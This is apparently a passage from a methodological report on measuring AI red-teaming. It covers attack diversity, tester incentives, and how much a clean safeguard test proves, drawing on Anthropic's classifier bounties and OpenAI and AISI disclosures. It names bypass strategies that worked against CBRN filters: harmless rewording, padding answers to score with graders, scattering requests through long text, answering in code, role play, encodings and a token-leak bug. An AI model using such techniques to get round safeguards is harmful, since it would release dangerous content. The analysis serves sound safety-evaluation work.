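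### Varied wording and varied strategy

Many automated methods measure variety by comparing the words or embeddings of two prompts. Wang and colleagues object that prompts can be far apart by either measure and still use the same attack. In a software-testing experiment described by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, Ammann and Knight slightly changed inputs that had caused failures in programs from the Knight and Leveson study. The probability that a program failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Similarly, whether a small change to a prompt creates a new test or repeats the previous one may depend on the weakness being tested.

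The objection also applies to the grid, because a style label describes how an attack disguises a request, while the safeguards may respond to something else. Slang, uncommon dialects and misspellings are three of the 11 styles, but a filter that first rewrites every message in standard English might block all three for the same reason. A single weakness could also fill a whole row of cells, since a chatbot that doesn't recognise a certain request as harmful may answer it in all 11 styles, including the one that uses no disguise.

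The 154 cells are therefore not 154 independent tests, and coverage can rise without any fall in ρ. To test whether forced diversity lowers ρ, a developer could take a system where some attacks succeed, randomly assign half of the testers to particular families, let the other half choose freely, and compare the two groups. The developer could also repair one weakness and rerun all the successful attacks. If attacks from six cells stop working after that repair, they all exploited the same weakness.

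### Personas as varied instructions

A developer can also keep the same attacker model and vary its instructions. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) added personas to RainbowPlus, an automated method that already rewrites prompts to suit different categories of harm and attack styles. A persona is a short description of an imaginary person, with details such as a job, home town and motives. Deng and colleagues wrote four personas and had a language model generate new ones to suit each prompt. They started from up to 150 harmful requests and attacked six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families.

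| Personas added to RainbowPlus | Average success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Expert: political strategist | 21% | 0.553 |
| Expert: historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Ordinary user: stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Ordinary user: yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

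Using the same expert persona throughout raised the success rate but made the prompts more alike, because they shared elements of that persona. Generating new experts raised both the success rate and the variety of the prompts. Generated personas of ordinary users produced the most varied prompts but raised the success rate only a little. Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives help attacks succeed, while everyday details make the wording more varied.

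The diversity score measures how few words the prompts share, not whether the attacks used different strategies. Personas are an easy way to vary the instructions, but GPT-4o wrote the prompts under every persona, so the attacker model stayed the same. A red teamer who tried the tool said most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group.

### Breadth and depth

That red teamer was one of 11 industry practitioners who each had about 30 minutes with an interactive version, in which people write their own personas and edit the resulting prompts. Those who edited more prompts had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One participant wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times. Another wrote the most personas, made three edits and never succeeded.

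These results seem to support the objection that breadth reduces depth. In a fixed session, trying a new persona leaves less time to refine an attack. But the cause could also run the other way, since people whose attacks are failing have more reason to try a new persona, and those who see a promising answer have more reason to keep editing. With 11 people, the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.91 to −0.14. Deng and colleagues treat both correlations as hypotheses for a larger study. They also counted successes, which may include several versions of one weakness.

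Depth and breadth conflict mostly when one person has limited time. A team can achieve both by having each tester work deeply on a few attack families and assigning different families to different testers. Ten testers with 100 attempts each could cover 20 families by taking two apiece, which leaves 50 attempts per family. If all ten tried every family, each would have only five attempts per family, and they might all give up at the same early stage. Under the first plan, however, a family's only tester may be bad at it. Giving each family to two testers, with 25 attempts each, reduces that risk and also lets the developer separate the effect of the family from the effect of the tester.

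### Recruiting people from different backgrounds

Public exercises can reach people a developer would never hire. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three such exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped run in late 2024. They argue that in-house teams are often too uniform and tend to use the developer's categories of harm instead of those that users would name.

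The first exercise was part of a pilot programme at the US standards agency NIST. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol online, and 457 did. They tried to make three language models give harmful dietary advice, get travel facts wrong or reveal the plots of films and television programmes.

The second took place in person at CAMLIS, a security conference, in October 2024. The organisers chose the red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the first exercise and divided them into two teams, which attacked office software and other products submitted by four companies. Kennedy and colleagues say the group still came from a broad range of cultures and disciplines. But choosing people by their scores on the same test favours those who are good at the same things, so the second group was probably more skilled than the first but less varied in its skills. Under the theory above, exchanging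 variety for skill helps a very small team but harms a large one.

Humane Intelligence worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on an exercise about cultural bias that covered nine countries and languages. The testers had a clear reason to differ in their strengths, because someone who doesn't know a language can hardly notice that an answer in it repeats a local stereotype. This design also costs more, since the organisers need reviewers who know each language and culture.

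Kennedy and colleagues do not report whether people from different backgrounds found different weaknesses, so the exercises don't show how much this kind of recruitment reduces correlation. It may not reduce it much. The programmers in the Knight and Leveson study included people with degrees in astronomy, biology and management science, and they still made the same mistakes in geometry and arithmetic. A different background helps if it changes what someone can find. In a test of whether a chatbot reveals dangerous chemistry, two chemists who know different attack techniques may overlap less in what they find than a chemist and a lawyer who learned their techniques from the same website.

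### Separating teams before they share

Teams that can read one another's results will copy what works, so a developer may want to keep them apart. Even when nobody breaks the rules, information can still pass between teams through the people running the project. In multi-version programming, one team's question could reveal an error in the specification, and managers would then send the correction to every team. An organiser who answers red teamers' questions in a shared channel may pass on hints in the same way.

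Isolation also has drawbacks. Airbus used separately written software in its A320 family of aircraft. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that communication was an important defence against errors in the requirements. Boeing used different types of processor instead.

Isolated red teams can similarly miss a bypass that needs two discoveries. Suppose an attack works only if someone finds a way past the input filter and a way past the output filter. Suppose also that each of two teams has an independent 30% chance of finding each part. A team working alone finds both parts 9% of the time, so at least one of two isolated teams succeeds 17% of the time. If the teams pool their discoveries, they have a 51% chance of finding each part and a 26% chance of finding both.

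Sharing doesn't always make people work alike. In the PersonaTeaming study, several participants said that suggestions from a language model were most useful when they had started repeating themselves. They often took an idea from a suggestion and applied it to a different kind of attack.

The developer can get most of both benefits by separating the teams at first and letting them share later. In the example, the teams could still pool their parts in the second stage and reach 26%. The separate lists from the first stage also give the developer data for capture–recapture, which fails once the teams have seen each other's finds. Attempts from the second stage help find bypasses, but the analyst should treat the two teams as one cluster from then on.

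### Paying for new weaknesses

Prize rules can discourage variety even when the organiser wants it. Suppose a tester has a template that works on half of the remaining targets, and every success earns $10. Each use of the template earns $5 on average. If a new idea has a 1% chance of working, a success would have to earn $500 to match that. Whenever a contest pays a flat rate per success, reusing the template is likely to be the better choice. An organiser can encourage new ideas by paying in full for the first attack that exploits a weakness and little or nothing for repeats.

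If testers earn a bonus for new attacks, someone has to decide what counts as new. If the rule compares wording, testers can collect the bonus by rewording an old attack. Having an expert judge each strategy is slow, and testers may dispute the result. A prize for the first report also rewards speed, which favours familiar techniques. Scoring by difficulty, as in Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, needs no judgement of novelty, but a team can break a difficult defence with an old technique.

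There is little evidence on how well such payments work with people. Wang and colleagues say in their quality-diversity paper that earlier efforts to reward automated attackers for novelty produced more varied attacks but lowered the success rate. A lower success rate may be acceptable to a developer who wants to know how many weaknesses there are.

Bonuses for new bypasses are least useful when the safeguards hold, because nobody earns one. Testers who expect this may give up early or move to an easier target, so a null result would partly reflect their lack of effort. A developer who wants to learn from failed attempts has to pay for them too, for example with a fixed fee for each strategy family that a tester explores thoroughly and documents.

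## What published safeguard tests report, and what readers can infer

People outside a company rarely see its red-team logs, so they can't estimate ρ or check which strategies the testers tried. They have to judge a null result from what the company publishes about the testing effort.

### Anthropic's first bounty exercise

In January 2025, Anthropic published a test of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous content on its way into or out of a model. The filters are trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic offered testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten of the test's questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

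Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. It used another of its models to score most applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and chose the highest scorers. Those invited ranged from university professors to newcomers, and most had jailbroken models before. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 of them as active testers, defined as those who sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. This definition would exclude a tester who evaded the filters nearly every time, though the results suggest that nobody did.

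To estimate the hours worked, Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into equal intervals and counted an interval in full if the tester sent at least one query in it. They chose the interval length that best matched the hours 69 testers reported in a survey. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Simply resampling the survey answers would have greatly understated the uncertainty. When they checked the method on testers they had held back, a range that should have contained the true total 99.9% of the time did so only about 90%. The testers may also have overstated their hours.

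The testers submitted 113 reports, of which 85 were valid, on topic and not replaced by a later version. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six at that level. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful tester answered six across all their reports.

The most successful reports mainly used two strategies. Some testers reworded the question in harmless terms, and others got the model to write answers long enough to collect points from the automated grader. The number of reports therefore overstates how many different weaknesses the testers found. The number of successful reports ranged from four on the hardest question to more than 30 on the easiest.

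One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a bug that let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after a filter had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it against the classifiers. That is fair as a measure of how well the classifiers work, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

The prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, so the company could not have released it in that form. Its null result is weak evidence about later systems, which had to refuse far less of that traffic.

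### Five clean days in a seven-day test

Anthropic next invited the public to attack a system with these filters for a week in February 2025. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with the system over about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions until the last two days, when four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

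If the demo had ended after five days, Anthropic would have had a null result. Assuming that the chats were spread evenly over the week, there would have been about 214,000 by then, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.0014% per chat. The final rate was four in 300,000, or 0.0013%, if each person who cleared all eight questions counts as one success. The bound would have been correct for the next chat, but readers could not have used it to predict that the system was about to fail.

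If all 339 testers had started by the fifth day, the bound per tester would have been 0.9%. By the end, 1.2% had succeeded. The bound covers only what testers can do in five days, and these testers had two more days. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted stronger testers or persuaded existing ones to keep going.

Anthropic set the length of the demo in advance and left the filters unchanged throughout, so it could not have patched the system and restarted the count until one run had no successful attacks. The reported total of 339 testers may leave out everyone who tried the first question and never passed it, because a chart shows the same number of people passing that question.

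### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the filters. The oldest checked requests and answers separately, and testers got past it by scattering a request through a long text or having the model answer in code. The newer versions read each answer together with the request. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

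| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Single classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the production version as the most robust of the four. The evidence for that ranking is weak because the production figure is based on one vulnerability. Even if all queries were independent, the 95% interval for its rate would run from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000, which includes the rates of the other three. If the production version were as vulnerable as the last generation, a test of this size would still find at most one vulnerability about 15% of the time. There is better evidence that the newer designs as a group are more robust than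 the last generation. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a count that low would occur only about 4% of the time if their rate were the same as the last generation's.

The queries were far from independent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, by counting five-minute intervals with activity, that testers spent 1,736 hours on the production version. Testers therefore averaged nine or ten queries per active interval, so they were probably sending rapid variations or using scripts. The rate also divides attacks by queries, which are different units. If each query asks one question, an attack that gets answers to six questions takes at least six queries, so 198,000 queries could contain at most 33,000 such attacks.

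The four tests may also have shared testers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced in May 2025 that participants in one bounty would move to the next, which tested the filters on Claude Opus 4. For the last two versions, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with their scoring guides. Experienced, better-informed testers should find more, which makes the newer versions' low rates somewhat more impressive.

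Tests of the two-stage version show how much a null result depends on who is testing. In 569,000 queries, nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty testers might never have found them, even with more queries.

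### What developers and institutes disclose

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not state how many requests the set contained or how similar they were. Suppose there were 1,000, built from 20 templates, with a correlation of 0.3 between requests from the same template. The margin of error on the 91.5% would be about 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 if the requests were independent. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol would still be clear, but Astra's exact refusal rate would be uncertain.

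In Astra's system card, the longer safety document released with a model, OpenAI says it repeated jailbreaks found in earlier tests and ran new rounds of automated red teaming. In its safety overview, OpenAI also says, in general terms, that Astra responded more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests from real use and human red teaming. Repeating old jailbreaks mainly checks whether earlier fixes still work.

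The table compares Anthropic's demo and successor paper with OpenAI's September announcement. It does not cover the Astra system card.

| Information | Anthropic's public demo, February 2025 | *Constitutional Classifiers++*, production version, January 2026 | *Path to Astra*, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | More than 300,000 chats | About 198,000 queries | Not stated |
| Hours | About 3,700 | 1,736 | Not stated |
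| Testers | 339 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Strategy families | Four types of successful attack, without counts | Examples, without counts | Not stated |
| Information shared between testers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Stopping rule | Seven days, set in advance | Not stated | Not stated |

Attempts and hours are the easiest figures for a developer to read from its logs, but they are among the least useful for judging dependence. A reader can't tell whether the 198,000 queries came from ten people or 200, or whether those people were sharing ideas in a chat group.

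Government institutes publish successful attacks as well as null results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that expert red teamers at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. It worked on every malicious query that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. One such finding proves that a bypass exists, whatever the effective sample size. The hours spent and the number of testers would help readers estimate how hard it would be for the next attacker to do the same.

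Other disclosures have similar gaps. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about advanced models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine gave the information needed to judge dependence between trials. Kaur calls the review preliminary.

A test result can mean different things depending on whether it counts prompts or responses. In the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic document, four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. As Kaur points out, users receive responses, and the rate per response can't be worked out from the card.

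### How far a clean record should move a reader

Kaur's July 2026 paper offers a way to weigh such results. It compares the probability of a result if the system is unsafe with its probability if the system is acceptably safe. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial produces harm in the unsafe case and q₀ the chance in the safe case. For n independent trials without harm:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

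Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.01 cuts them by a factor of 100.

The ratio a regulator should require depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a release unnecessarily, and starts from even odds. Kaur shows that the ratio must then be 0.01 or lower. If the safe rate is half the unsafe rate, reaching 0.01 takes 915 prompts without harm when the unsafe rate is 1%, and 9,204 when it is 0.1%.

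A test that finds a harmful response can still be evidence of a lower failure rate. In a test of 520 prompts, exactly one harmful response is nearly seven times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average. But if the question is whether the system can be broken at all, one reproducible bypass shows that it can, however many other attempts have failed.

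These sample sizes all assume approximately independent trials. To see how much that assumption can matter, suppose 46 testers make 200 attempts each and every attempt fails. The total of 9,200 attempts is almost exactly what the regulator needs to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The table shows the ratio under three assumptions about the testers, and the middle row uses the beta-binomial model.

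| Assumption | ρ | Likelihood ratio | Odds of the unsafe rate fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 0 | 0.010 | 100 |
| Success rates follow a beta distribution | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Each tester's attempts share one fate | 1 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

When ρ is 0.1, evidence that seemed overwhelming is about as informative as a single coin toss. The regulator would need about 320 testers, or 64,000 attempts, to meet the original standard. Putting the effective sample size of 440 into Kaur's formula would give a ratio of 0.80, which is too pessimistic under this model. Kaur calls this substitution a rough shortcut and recommends modelling the clusters directly.

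The table also assumes that attempts are equally correlated in safe and unsafe systems, which may be false. Suppose the unsafe system has a weakness that one tester in 1,000 can exploit every time, while the safe system has an independent 0.05% chance of failing on each attempt. All 46 testers would fail to break the unsafe system 96% of the time, but the safe one only 1% of the time. A clean record would then multiply the odds that the system is unsafe by 95. This case is deliberately extreme, but it shows that an analyst has to consider how each kind of system would fail, as well as how often.

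Kaur avoids much of the problem with adaptive attackers by treating a whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last response, has completed one trial. For a second trial, someone else, or an automated attacker with a new random seed, must start with nothing carried over from the first. The developer also needs to know how often such a campaign would break an unsafe system, and Kaur suggests measuring this on a system with a known weakness. Developers often have such a system but seldom publish the result.

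Anthropic's last-generation filters can serve as a rough substitute. In 695,000 queries, testers found four attacks on them that drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. At that rate, the 198,000 queries on the production version would have produced 1.1 such attacks on average. Testers found none, which would happen 32% of the time if the attacks were independent and the new version were as weak as the old. Finding none is therefore only about three times as likely for a system that can't be broken as for one like the last generation. If a few skilled testers made most of the discoveries, the difference would be smaller. The higher rewards and extra guidance tend to make it larger.

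### A percentage or a list

When no attempt succeeds, a developer can report an upper bound on the success rate, along with the correlation between attempts (ρ) that it assumes, such as "below 2.2% of attempts, with 95% confidence, if ρ is 0.07". Regulators can compare the bound with a limit set in advance. Readers who think ρ should be higher can recalculate the bound, which they can't do if the developer reports only the number of attempts.

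But the developer has to choose ρ, and a test in which every attack fails gives no basis for choosing it. In the earlier example of 50 testers, the same 10,000 failed attempts supported bounds from 0.03% to 5.8%, depending on ρ. Journalists and executives will probably repeat the percentage and leave out the assumed ρ. The percentage also applies only to attacks like those tested unless, as Kaur notes, there is reason to think the results carry over to others.

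The alternative is a list of the strategies that testers tried, which requires no value for ρ. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Anthropic has called red teaming a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative tests, and a list fits that view. A reader who knows of a strategy that isn't on the list can see the gap, and when someone invents a new attack, the developer can tell whether the old test covered it.

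However, a list of failed strategies doesn't show how hard the testers tried. Testers in Anthropic's first exercise used role play, encodings and prompt injection, among other techniques, without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later named all three among the most successful strategies in its public demo. The filters may have differed, but the example suggests that a strategy on a list of failures could still work. A developer can also pad a list by splitting one strategy into five. And a detailed list helps attackers decide what to try next, which is a reason to give the full version only to a regulator or a government institute.

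Kaur's proposed reporting form has 22 entries, including the unit of a trial, ρ, the effective sample size and a bound adjusted for clustering. It also covers results on attack families that the developer held back from training. It has no entry for what testers shared with one another or for the rule that ended the test, and both can change how much evidence a null result provides.

The two kinds of summary work better together. A developer could list each strategy family with the number of testers and attempts behind it, then give an upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed with similar effort. Calculating this bound per tester requires no assumption about how one person's attempts are correlated. In Anthropic's first exercise, none of the 183 active testers found a universal jailbreak after an average of about 26 hours each. If those testers were independent draws from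 a larger population, the bound is 1.6% at 95% confidence. Readers can't calculate the same bound for the 2026 production version, because Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many people attacked it.
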